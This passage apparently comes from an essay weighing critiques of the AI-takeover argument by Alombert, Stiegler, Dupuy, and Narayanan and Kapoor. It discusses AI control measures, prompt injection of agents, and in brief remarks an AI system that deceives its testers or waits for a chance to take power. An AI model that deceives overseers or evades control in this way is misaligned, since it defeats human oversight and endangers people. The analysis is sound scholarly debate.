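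Alombert thinks the important event is the automation of expression. In Plato's story, people hand over their memory to writing. She argues that people who ask ChatGPT for a text hand over their imagination as well. To write a letter, a person has to draw on their memories and experience and imagine the reader. Nobody else has the same experiences or wishes, so nobody else would write quite the same letter. If a program writes it, a probable sequence of words replaces the person's own.

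Alombert (2025), in *Pharmacologie de l' « intelligence artificielle »*, calls this the proletarianization of expression. She contrasts the French government's July 2025 slogan, "Dare to use AI!", with Immanuel Kant's motto for the Enlightenment, "Dare to know!" Kant mocked people who felt no need to think as long as they could pay others to do it for them, and Alombert extends this criticism to people who can pay for a ChatGPT subscription. She relies on a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as evidence that users become dependent, though she admitted to Verdier and Lemoine that the study may not be representative.

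Verdier offered a small piece of counterevidence. He had overheard his twenty-year-old daughter calling a man a real bastard for writing his break-up letter with ChatGPT. One remark proves little, but it suggests that people may still value the effort of expression and blame those who avoid it.

Alombert also fears for trust, because platforms and journals are filling up with automatically generated songs, videos and papers. People may come to believe false things, but the worst result, she told Verdier and Lemoine, would be that they stop believing anything because they know that any text or recording may be fake. She argues that a society in which nobody believes anybody cannot function for long, and compares this with Kant's argument that lying works only as long as most people tell the truth.

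None of this depends on whether machines think. Alombert reads Alan Turing's 1950 article on the imitation game as a forecast of machines that deceive, and she says that engineers have made great progress in building them. In her account, a chatbot can deceive a person without intending to, because it says "I" and the user takes it for somebody. She therefore accepts that a machine without a mind can have an ability that would be very useful in a takeover. She does not consider whether it could also use that ability to reach a goal.

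### The industrial model and the remedies

Lemoine asked Alombert why she stressed the poison if every technique is a pharmakon. Alombert answered that algorithms are both remedy and poison, but that the large technology companies deploy generative AI under an "intrinsically toxic" business model. They take other people's texts and data without paying for them, and they profit when users become attached to a chatbot. She thinks better habits would not be enough. The companies' products would have to work differently, which would require other business models and other politics. Stiegler had similarly said in Shanghai that algorithms could serve knowledge only with different data structures and a new kind of economy.

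Alombert's favourite example of a remedy is Wikipedia. She grants that it has many problems, but its contributors interpret sources, argue over them and correct each other under public rules, so readers have a reason to trust the result. Users of ChatGPT enter a request and receive an answer, but they cannot inspect or change how it works. Alombert also recommends Tournesol, a platform where citizens rate videos for their usefulness to the public. Its algorithm recommends videos according to those ratings instead of simply promoting whatever people watch most.

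In the conversation she also mentioned Pol.is, which helps large groups with opposed opinions find proposals they can all accept. She had helped develop a tool that transcribes recorded lectures and broadcasts and takes researchers straight to the moment when someone says a given word. She pointed out that the same kind of technology can be used to build a chatbot that saves people from searching or a tool that makes them better at it.

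Alombert also proposes laws to stop chatbots from using the first person and to make social networks open their feeds to outside recommendation algorithms. With the economist Gaël Giraud, she has suggested that AI companies pay into a common fund for new cultural work and contributory platforms. She wants pupils to learn to write with a pencil before they write prompts. Verdier agreed and gave the example of French naval officers, who begin their training on a sailing ship.

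One of these measures would reduce the danger of a takeover, though most would not. Alombert wants developers to give up the "myth" of artificial general intelligence and build small, local models for specific tasks. She told Verdier and Lemoine that communities should decide together which tasks to automate. Premise 1 begins "unless somebody prevents it", and a world that followed her advice would have prevented it. Carlsmith's estimate would also fall. Her reasons are economic, ecological and social, but somebody who fears a takeover could support the same policy. However, the policy would have to bind every company and country able to build the larger systems, and she does not explain how it could.

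### Agents and alignment

None of these texts mentions the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence. Stiegler's lecture and Alombert's two 2025 articles do not discuss AI alignment either, but Alombert did in 2026, near the end of her conversation with Verdier and Lemoine.

Before that, Alombert had twice mentioned agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions. She expects them to transform work, production and daily life, but she left them aside to concentrate on generative AI. Later she called them a security risk, because an attacker can slip instructions into the material an agent reads. This weakness is real, but a hijacked agent serves the attacker's goal, whereas the takeover argument is about an agent that has acquired a goal nobody chose. Alombert does not discuss that case.

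Alignment came up because Verdier mentioned Anthropic's "constitutional AI", which he mistook for an attempt to align its models with the US Constitution. (The constitution in question is one that Anthropic wrote.) Alombert replied that aligning AI systems with values is of course important, but that people would first have to agree on the values. Even if a chatbot followed its company's moral code perfectly, she would still think it wrong to put a machine that says "I" in front of teenagers to capture their attention and data. She said that drug companies study side effects before they sell a medicine to millions of people, and asked why digital companies do not. She thought it more urgent to align industrial development with ecology and democracy.

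This is her strongest argument, and anyone who hopes that alignment research alone will make AI safe for society has to answer it. Even if engineers made every system do exactly what its developers intended, pupils could still stop learning to write, and a few companies could still decide how millions of people get their information.

But Alombert's argument assumes a chatbot that is already well aligned with its company's values, and premise 4 is that developers cannot reliably produce one. She asks whose values a system should have, but gives no reason to think that anybody's values can be reliably put into it, which is what people who fear a takeover doubt. If they are right, a democratic assembly that agreed on every value would face the same difficulty as a private company.

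### Moore's criticism of Stiegler

Stiegler repeated Kelly's charge that believers in a coming superintelligence rely on assumptions without evidence. Gerald Moore of Durham University, a friend and close collaborator of Stiegler's, makes a similar charge against him. Moore, who co-wrote Stiegler's last collective book along with Alombert and Ross, points out in *Crediting Stiegler* (2024) that Stiegler attacked computational capitalism for its pursuit of certainty while defending his own views with "dogmatic certainty".

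Moore finds that Stiegler argued patiently in his early books, but that the later ones often lack both the careful reading and the evidence that their dire diagnoses require. He cites one contributor to the same journal issue who hears an "almost oracular tone" in the late work, and another who complains of new terms that Stiegler never developed into proper concepts. A passage on e-flux illustrates this style. Stiegler writes, without offering any survey, that all of us more or less think the Anthropocene will most likely end fatally, and asks why we do not say so.

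Moore also questions the remedies. Stiegler had set up an experiment in the Plaine Commune district north of Paris, where residents, businesses and academics were to research local problems together. He privately called it a failure and blamed poor funding and politicians' short-term thinking. Its most visible project is a clinic for young children who spend too much time on screens, and one of the clinic's more notable achievements was a local babysitting network. Moore's harder problem is that participation alone does not guarantee knowledge, since people who promoted hydroxychloroquine against Covid-19 were also members of the public taking part in research. Wikipedia deals with this through rules about sources and constant correction, and any platform modelled on it will need something similar.

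Moore does not conclude that Stiegler was wrong, and an oracular tone refutes nobody. But it does mean that readers cannot accept Stiegler's claims about machines and thought on his authority. They have to examine the claims one at a time, and four of them bear on the argument for a takeover:

1. Machines have no aims, because an AI system only carries out calculations that people have set up, so premise 2 is false.
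2. Calculation cannot create, because a program extends the patterns in past data while real thought breaks with them, so machines will lack some of the abilities that premises 1 and 6 require.
3. The fear of superintelligence is an ideology, which comes from Silicon Valley and hides the people who make the decisions behind the machine.
4. The real loss is human knowledge, which people are already giving up to machines whether or not any machine ever takes control.

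## Jean-Pierre Dupuy's catastrophism

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher and engineer who taught at the École polytechnique and Stanford, takes the end of humanity seriously as a possibility. He has written about it for more than twenty years, mostly with nuclear war and climate change in mind, so he might seem a natural ally for people who fear an AI takeover. His 2002 book, *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, sets out his method, *enlightened catastrophism*, which treats a catastrophe as fixed in the future so that people will act to prevent it. In English, he calls it "enlightened doomsaying".

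### Knowing without believing

Dupuy's method starts from a sentence by the German philosopher Hans Jonas: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." Dupuy quotes it in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, along with Jonas's warning against laughing at alarmists when a disaster doesn't happen, since their alarm may have prevented it. Jonas's prophet, unlike a weather forecaster, succeeds only if the prediction turns out to be false.

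Dupuy illustrates this with a parable by Günther Anders, who studied alongside Jonas. Noah is tired of warning of a flood that nobody takes seriously. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a man in mourning may wear, and a curious crowd asks him who has died. He answers that they did, tomorrow. That evening a carpenter knocks on his door and offers to help him build an ark so that the prophecy "may become false".

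Noah's neighbours had enough information. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a talk from April 2005, Dupuy said the obstacle was that "we do not believe what we know". He cited the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. When the war came, Bergson was struck by how little fuss there was. Primo Levi wondered why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the platform at Auschwitz, and quoted an old German saying that what is morally impossible cannot exist.

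*Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005) also cites the English researcher David Fleming's finding that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think it has a solution. These are striking cases and not a systematic study, and Dupuy and Grinbaum grant that people sometimes see a catastrophe coming and adjust. But if disbelief is a common obstacle, more evidence alone will not overcome it.

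### Two pictures of time

Dupuy thinks people fail to believe in catastrophes partly because of how they picture the future. In the ordinary picture, which he calls *occurring time*, the past is fixed and the future branches like a decision tree. The French traffic service Bison futé works within this picture when it tells drivers when the roads will be jammed, so that some of them will travel at another time. If the roads then stay clear, nobody accuses the service of contradicting itself, because it only described what would happen if drivers kept to their plans.

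An ordinary warning of catastrophe has the same logic, and Dupuy's only objection to it is that it leaves people unmoved. He writes in *The War That Must Not Occur* (published in English in 2023), "If catastrophe is merely possible, then its non-occurrence is equally possible." People can always assume that they are on one of the branches where it doesn't occur.

In his alternative, *projected time*, the future is as fixed as the past, and an event that never happens was impossible all along. Time forms a loop because people react to the future they expect, and their reactions bring it about. A forecast in projected time has to be a *fixed point*, meaning that it still comes true after people have heard it and reacted to it. Dupuy's favourite example is postwar French economic planning. The planners looked for an image of the future attractive enough for people to want and credible enough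 for them to act on. If steelmakers expect car factories to expand, and carmakers expect plenty of steel, both will invest and both will be right.

It is much harder to find a fixed point when the announced future is one that nobody wants:

| Announcement | Reaction | Outcome | Does the announcement come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe will happen | People heed the warning and act | No catastrophe | No |
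| The catastrophe will happen | People think it inevitable and give up | Catastrophe | Yes |
| The catastrophe will not happen | People become careless | Catastrophe | No |
| The catastrophe will not happen, barring an accident | People stay on guard against the accident | No catastrophe, barring an accident | Yes |

The first two lines contain the paradox. If people avert the announced catastrophe, it was never the future, but if it is the future, they have no reason to act. The last line is Dupuy's solution. In 2005 he gave the accident a very small probability, ε, and claimed that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε *because* it fails with probability ε.

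Dupuy means that the remaining danger, ε, keeps people on guard. If ε were exactly zero, they would have nothing to fear, so they would relax and the protection would disappear.

He also insists that the fixed future contains both the catastrophe and its absence, and that these are not two alternative futures. He calls this a superposition, a term from quantum mechanics, and describes such a future as *indeterminate* rather than uncertain. A person is uncertain about a face-down card because it already has a value they don't know, whereas an indeterminate future has no hidden value for better research to uncover.

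### Nuclear deterrence

Dupuy developed these ideas mainly by thinking about nuclear weapons. *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (Dupuy, 2021) starts from the problem that a nuclear threat is hard to believe. Suppose one country threatens to destroy another if attacked, and the other attacks anyway, wiping out part of the first country's territory. The first country's leaders now gain nothing by retaliating, because both sides would then be annihilated. If the attacker can foresee this, the threat does not deter it.

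Nuclear powers also cannot prove that they would carry out their threats. Criminal law deters people partly because some break it and others see them punished, but even one failure of nuclear deterrence would be too many.

Some theorists therefore dropped the threat. In their doctrine of *existential deterrence*, the weapons deter simply because they exist. "It is our military capacities that matter, not our intentions", wrote the philosopher David Lewis. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought that deterrence worked well largely because of a lurking fear that it might fail. Dupuy argues that this makes sense only in projected time, where nuclear war is part of the future as an accident that any crisis could set off. Leaders who foresee that accident hold back without anybody threatening them.

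In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (April 2020), Dupuy connects this with the near misses of the Cold War, when the world came very close to nuclear war dozens of times. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that deterrence had not worked and that humanity had been lucky. Dupuy suggests that the near misses may also have protected people from complacency. He compares them with his daughter's flight from Rio to Paris, which she took the day before the same flight disappeared at sea. He was still shaken years later, and doubts he would have felt the same if she had flown a year earlier.

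The historical record fits both explanations, and Dupuy admits that no data can decide between them. In the 2023 book he even doubts that deterrence is the main reason for the long absence of nuclear war, because governments have seldom practised it in its pure form, which requires giving up any missile defence. The example therefore illustrates what an indeterminate future would be like, but it is not evidence that the method has saved anyone. Dupuy does not recommend deterrence either. In projected time the potential and the actual coincide, so a state that can kill a billion people has in a sense already killed them, and he calls this a moral abomination.

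We might learn less from near misses with AI than from nuclear ones. A missile crisis frightens both sides, but Carlsmith raised the possibility that an AI system could wait for its chance, and such a system would frighten nobody until it acted.

### Precaution and expected value

Governments already have a rule, the precautionary principle, for dangers that science has not confirmed. Under the French Barnier law of 1995, a lack of certainty must not delay "effective and proportionate" measures, at an acceptable cost, against grave and irreversible damage. Dupuy and Grinbaum ask how anyone could make a measure proportionate to damage of unknown size.

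They also object that the precautionary principle treats uncertainty as a gap that more research could fill. An ecosystem can absorb damage for centuries and then suddenly collapse, so the warning signs appear too late. Nor can anyone predict a future that depends on later discoveries, because predicting a discovery would mean making it now. Dupuy's main objection is that the principle attributes inaction to uncertainty, when the real obstacle is that people don't believe the catastrophe will happen.

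The economist Olivier Godard gives the precautionary principle a more modest role. In *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme*, he distinguishes it from a rule of abstention, which would bar any product without certain proof of its safety. In his view, precaution mainly means taking possible threats into account early. A regulator can do that without first convincing anyone that a disaster is fated, a considerable advantage over Dupuy's method.

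Bostrom compares dangers by their expected value, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the future could contain 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) lives. A policy that lowers the chance of losing them by one in a million then saves 10 billion (10¹⁰) lives on average. By this reasoning, a tiny change in the probability of extinction can outweigh almost any present benefit.

Dupuy rejects the use of probabilities for unique catastrophes. Since the statistician Leonard Savage's work in the 1950s, decision theorists have let people supply their own probabilities where they lack measured ones. Dupuy complains that this treats a guess about a unique catastrophe like the known odds of drawing a ball from an urn. He also thinks that probabilities leave out part of the moral question. Someone who bets on black when two thirds of the balls are black has bet well even if a white one comes out.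 But people judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who skids across an empty crossing, although both took the same risk. Dupuy thinks the outcome will likewise affect how later generations judge humanity's technological choices. Jonas concluded that people facing such stakes should look at the worst case and make sure it never happens.

Carlsmith's 5% is a guess of the kind Dupuy distrusts, though the steps behind it still show a critic which claims to attack.

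### What Dupuy says about machines

Dupuy's warnings about machines come mostly from his work on nanotechnology and its convergence with biology, computing and cognitive science. In 2005 he and Grinbaum traced the danger to a 1948 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann. Researchers had recently shown that a network of artificial neurons could compute any behaviour that someone could describe completely and unambiguously. Von Neumann replied that for a complex ability, such as noticing visual analogies, the simplest description might be the network itself. If so, engineers could not write down in advance what the network should do. He predicted that the builder of such automata would soon be as helpless before them as people are before complex natural phenomena.

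Dupuy and Grinbaum add that engineers will come to want this, and will know they have succeeded "when they are surprised by their own creations". Humanity will therefore lose its hold on its creations "by design", not by error or terror.

Dupuy repeated this claim in *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, an essay on the website Metanexus, written around 2008 and dated 2011. There he explained that "design" had come to mean "not mastery, but non-mastery and out-of-controlness". He took the word "out-of-controlness" from Kevin Kelly, whom Stiegler later relied on for the charge that superintelligence is a myth. Kelly had written that the more powerful a technology is, the more it is inherently out of control.

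Dupuy has said less about AI itself. In the 2005 talk he cited the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species, but he soon moved on to oil and the climate. The introduction to the 2023 book does not name AI, though it lists nanobiotechnologies, synthetic biology, human genome editing "and the like" as technologies that "may escape the control of their inventors".

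In *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement* ("It will not be a bang but a long whimper"), Dupuy (2022) calls Bostrom the official philosopher of transhumanism. He explains that Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers both humanity's extinction and its failure to rise above its present condition. According to Dupuy, transhumanists admit that the technologies they rely on to reach this higher condition, synthetic biology, nanobiotechnology and AI, are also the most likely path to extinction. He cites Bostrom's estimate of a 20% chance of apocalypse by the end of the century and the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of 50%. He compares the transhumanists' goal to the eye of a cyclone, which is perfectly calm but surrounded by the most violent winds.

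In these statements, Dupuy warns of a general danger, that people build things they can neither predict nor control, and sometimes prefer them that way. This supports part of premise 4, since developers who cannot predict a system's behaviour will also find it hard to verify its goals. Dupuy is also pessimistic about voluntary restraint, which premise 1 leaves open as a way of preventing dangerous systems. He recalls that biotechnologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to set rules for their own research, and that the rules failed within a few years.

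But he does not argue that AI systems will surpass the best humans at research or strategy, which is the rest of premise 1. None of these texts discusses whether such systems would pursue goals, whether intelligence brings good goals with it, whether most goals favour gaining power, or whether machines could defeat human resistance. An engineered bacterium can escape control without aiming at anything, so showing that a machine will take power from its makers, and not just surprise them, requires premises about its goals.

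Dupuy was more interested in what the study of thinking machines does to people. In the Metanexus essay he wrote that cognitive science had always aimed at "the mechanization of the mind, not the humanization of the machine". He fears that people who regard themselves as machines will lose the moral resources they need to govern their growing powers. This would be a separate danger from a takeover, and it resembles Alombert's worries about automated expression.

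### Collapse and long decline

In 2020 Dupuy criticised the *collapsologues*, French writers who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation. One of them, the politician Yves Cochet, had called the collapse certain by about 2030 and said people could change its course only marginally. Dupuy considers the collapsologues' cause just and agrees that nobody can rule out such a collapse. But he thinks people who hear that it is certain will panic or give up. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote that anyone certain of an imminent war helps to bring it about, while anyone certain of peace grows careless and lets war happen.

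Some collapse theorists had credited Dupuy with the idea that people are most likely to avoid a catastrophe if they are certain it will happen. He calls that idea absurd. He uses *necessary* to describe the future and *certain* to describe what somebody knows about it. A person who is certain of disaster has no reason to act, but she does have one if she believes that the future is fixed, that its content is still indeterminate, and that her own actions help to fix it.

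The AI takeover argument mostly avoids this mistake because it is a conditional warning, like Bison futé's. Yudkowsky and Soares say what will happen *if* anyone builds a superintelligence. Such a warning involves no paradox and does not need projected time, although a reader who forgets the "if" may still react as Jaspers feared.

Two years later, Dupuy wrote that people should perhaps most fear a long worsening of present troubles, rather than a great catastrophe. His subject was climate change, and his example was Easter Island. Two archaeologists, Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, dispute the familiar story that the islanders cut down their trees and their society collapsed. They argue that rats destroyed the trees and that the people adapted, partly by eating the rats, and they consider this a success. Dupuy points out that the islanders also stopped carving their statues, and asks whether we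 want to live like that.

A slow decline can also end abruptly, and Dupuy uses a fable by the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot to explain why nobody may see the end coming. A sailor crosses a body of water in thick fog. It may be a pond, a lake or an ocean, and he cannot see the far shore until he is within a day's sail of it. The sizes follow a *fractal* distribution, in which very large values are much more common than in a bell curve. In a simple case, the chance that a crossing takes more than *t* days is proportional to 1/*t*². The sailor's best estimate is then:

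expected days left after *t* days at sea = *t*

After ten days he should expect ten more, and after a hundred days a hundred more. His estimate is therefore longest just before the shore appears. His reasoning is sound, because every day without land is evidence that he is on a larger body of water.

Dupuy suspects that the fraudster Bernard Madoff reasoned this way as his pyramid scheme expanded, and he thinks technological optimism likewise grows with each success. A long run of AI systems that caused no disaster could reassure people for equally good reasons. The fable explains why reasonable people might be least worried just before a disaster, but it does not show that one is near.

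The essay ends with a calculation that Dupuy takes from the investor Peter Thiel. Suppose capitalism has a 10% chance of surviving, and a share will be worth $100 if it does. The share's expected value seems to be $10, yet Thiel thinks that in recent bubbles investors paid close to $100, because they considered only the futures in which they survived. Dupuy compares this to a lottery advertising that all its winners bought a ticket. The investors reason better than this comparison suggests, because the cash they kept would also be worthless after the collapse. But if they reason this way, high share prices are poor evidence that they expect to be safe.

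Dupuy does not apply the idea of a long decline to control over machines, though people could in principle lose that slowly too.

### Objections to the method

Dupuy argues that the future can be fixed and still depend on what people do, just as the past is fixed and depended on what they did. This is a coherent answer to the objection that a fixed future which people can avert is a contradiction. But he also says that an event which never happens was always impossible, and he writes in the 2023 book that people may be able to postpone catastrophe for ever. A catastrophe postponed for ever never happens, so by his own definition it was always impossible and there was nothing to postpone.

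The indeterminate future is supposed to solve this problem, but Dupuy has not described it consistently. In 2005 he gave the accident a probability, which he compared with probabilities in quantum mechanics. In 2020 he wrote that no probability could apply to the accident, because probabilities require alternatives and a necessary future has none. He added that the quantum analogy would raise too many problems.

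A forecaster can also allow for the effect of her own forecast without leaving ordinary branching time. Suppose that when she announces a probability *p* of catastrophe, people take precautions that bring the real probability to 60% − 2*p*, or to zero if that number is negative. If she announces 0%, people relax and the real figure is 60%. If she announces 30%, they work so hard that it drops to zero. Her forecast is accurate only if

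*p* = 60% − 2*p*, so *p* = 20%

This is a fixed point, and it requires neither fate nor superposition. Dupuy could still reply that people dismiss a 20% chance and would take a fixed future more seriously. That may be true, but it is a claim about psychology that psychologists could test.

In 2020 Dupuy offered a more modest version, in which a group adopts the fixed future as a convention. This is coherent, but it is unclear whether people who do not believe what they know would be moved by something they had agreed to pretend. He also says a lone prophet's method works better when the audience does not realise it is taking part. A public body that warned people about AI in that way would be deceiving them.

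The method also has trouble ranking dangers. If people should treat every possible monumental catastrophe as bound to happen, they have the same reason to act against nuclear war, climate collapse and an AI takeover. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related objection in *Au-delà du principe de précaution* (2010). He argues that the regulation required by strong versions of the precautionary principle always creates risks of its own, so the principle forbids what it demands and "leads in no direction at all". Dupuy's 2022 essay contains an example. For transhumanists, failing to develop the new technologies would itself be an existential catastrophe, so by Dupuy's rule they should believe that disaster is bound to happen whether or not AI is built.

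Dupuy can answer that he wants to make people take a danger seriously, not to divide a budget among several dangers, and that estimates for unique events give a false sense of precision. But governments have to divide budgets. They could use rough estimates to choose which dangers to work on, then use his exercise to persuade people to act, although he would dislike the estimates.

Finally, prophets lose credibility when the disaster they predict does not happen. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow declared that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their armaments. Dupuy takes the story from the economist Thomas Schelling, who remarked that nobody seemed to find Snow's statement extravagant at the time. Jonas defends false alarms on the grounds that the warning may have prevented the disaster. This does not help Snow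 much, because war did not come even though the superpowers did not make the drastic cuts he had demanded.

The defence is also empty if no outcome could count against the alarmists who use it. If an AI takeover does not occur, someone who warned of it can fairly claim to have helped prevent it only if they can point to something people did because of the warning, such as passing a law or withdrawing a system, and show that this removed the danger.

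## The thesis that AI is a normal technology

Dupuy looks for ways to make people believe in catastrophes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that belief in one catastrophe, the escape of a superintelligence, already has too much influence on AI policy. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

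Narayanan and Kapoor describe the outcome they consider most typical and attach no probabilities to it. They also leave out military AI, because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. This is a large omission for anyone worried about an AI takeover, since armed forces have obvious uses for a system that is good at strategy.

### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages of AI progress that people often conflate. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies build applications with them, such as a tool for drafting contracts. Then people and organisations adopt the applications, which often means changing how they work. Each stage moves at its own speed, and most benefits and harms arrive only with adoption, so a sudden advance in methods need not transform society quickly.

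The main example in "AI as Normal Technology" is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from the motors only after rearranging whole buildings around the production line, retraining workers and changing how they hired.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes can cause serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet spotted the infection. Self-driving cars improved through the same kind of feedback loop as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours, but they took more than two decades because letting them learn by crashing would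 have been too dangerous.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human ability, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The reply points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades of work on self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently their software learned rather than a fixed limit. It also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, although the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years approving a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their own. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

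Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that such figures count people who have tried a tool, and give little information about how much they use it or for what. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

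Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case about the average user, at least on these numbers from 2024 and 2025. But the average user's adoption matters less for a takeover than for economic growth. The AI Futures Project names AI companies, governments and armed forces as the groups whose adoption would matter most. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it has trained it, without waiting for hospitals to change their procedures.

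Slow adoption therefore counts against only the part of premise 1 that says developers will *deploy* systems that outperform the best humans. It bears more on premise 6, because if powerful systems reach banks, power grids and ministries one at a time, people have more chances to see a failure and stop before it spreads.

### Keeping capable systems weak

Narayanan and Kapoor propose talking about capability and power instead of intelligence, where power is the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. As they reconstruct the danger, more capable systems gain more power, and people then lose control of them. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they try to align them in the hope that powerful machines will be friendly. Narayanan and Kapoor would let capabilities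 grow but prevent the systems from gaining that power.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines will leave people far behind in the skills that matter. In chess, calculation speed is decisive, and a human working with a program can do little better than follow its advice, but they think few real tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, premise 1 fails for one of the four kinds of work it lists, and premise 6 is weaker, since a system without its own factories would need human helpers.

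The AI Futures Project replies that there is no reason for the limit to be at the human level. In 1980, someone might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Researchers later found "superforecasters" who beat them, and then ways of combining many forecasts that beat any individual. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this supports their own point, because human ability has always included human tools, and better tools improve both sides of the comparison. This is true as long as the human contributes something. If strategy turned out to resemble chess, "a person with AI" would be a person who does what the AI recommends, so the fact that nobody could beat the pair would not be very reassuring.

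Most of the case in "AI as Normal Technology" rests on control. Narayanan and Kapoor list methods engineers already use on other dangerous systems: audits before release, monitoring during use, circuit breakers that halt a process when it crosses a threshold, and the cybersecurity rule of least privilege, which gives a program access only to what its task requires. They don't want a human to approve every action, since that person would soon approve them without checking. They expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work, and they expect market forces to drive the change because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying.

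This directly attacks premise 6, and it doesn't depend on anyone solving alignment. "AI as Normal Technology" treats premise 4 less consistently. It compares the familiar machine that turns the world into paperclips to a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. A robot that took the order literally might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owner would switch it off long before anyone trusted it with something important. This comparison addresses a machine that misunderstands its orders, but not the more worrying case of a machine that passes its tests in order to keep a goal of its own.

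Narayanan and Kapoor address this version of the argument and grant that leading AI models have already shown some deception. They call it "a mere engineering problem" and note that developers can look inside a system and use other AI systems to catch it. That may work, but their own history of industrial safety suggests it would not when harms are hard to trace. Careless self-driving car companies fell behind because everyone could see whose car had crashed. Social media companies faced no such penalty because nobody could easily trace a harm to a particular algorithm. If a deceptive system behaved well until it had an advantage, customers would have even less to punish its maker for.

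The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while systems are roughly as able as people, but expects it to fail later. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else, whom a good password will stop. Spy agencies have excellent computer security but still check whether their own employees work for the enemy, and the project compares alignment to that check. The comparison assumes that an AI system will be as formidable as Mossad, which is the point in dispute. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network, which had no active defenders, in every completed run.

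Narayanan and Kapoor give the other premises less attention. On premise 2, they single out systems trained to maximise one score over a long period as especially prone to misalignment, but they expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. They do not argue against the orthogonality thesis (premise 3). They say the paperclip story (premise 5) rests on assumptions that may or may not be true.

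### Speculative risks and resilience

That last remark is part of a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already settled, and more measurements revealed it. By contrast, nobody can find out today whether there will be a nuclear war in the next ten years, because that depends on things that have not happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if the true risk might be zero and research could show that it is. They count catastrophic misalignment as speculative, like the asteroid.

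In the terms of the bridge example, this undercuts the takeover argument without rebutting it. The AI Futures Project objects that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for one before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. The group also recalls that in early March 2020 some sensible people thought a Covid-19 pandemic too speculative to worry about. It admits that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly tell governments to ignore speculative risks. The asteroid is an odd example for playing down a risk, since astronomers responded to it by taking measurements until they knew how large the risk was.

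Narayanan and Kapoor want more measurement, and they make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. Like Dupuy, they distrust probabilities for unprecedented events. They point out that an insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but nobody has a basis for estimating the risk from AI in either way.

For governments, they recommend *resilience*, which means preparing to absorb harm instead of trying to predict and prevent all of it. Many of these measures, such as a healthy press, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for critical software, would help whatever AI turns out to be. They reject *nonproliferation*, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. They think it is unenforceable and makes everyone depend on a few models with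 the same flaws. Computer worms spread in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many machines ran Windows.

"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges the danger if its thesis is wrong. Open models and competition spread power among people, which helps against monopolies and authoritarian governments, but would also make a runaway superintelligence harder to contain. The paper favours going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course.

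### The joint statement and the 2026 revision

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines *strong AGI* as systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans do faster and more cheaply. Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They also agree that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, AI would no longer be a normal technology, and the normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, two to four years later than their April estimates.

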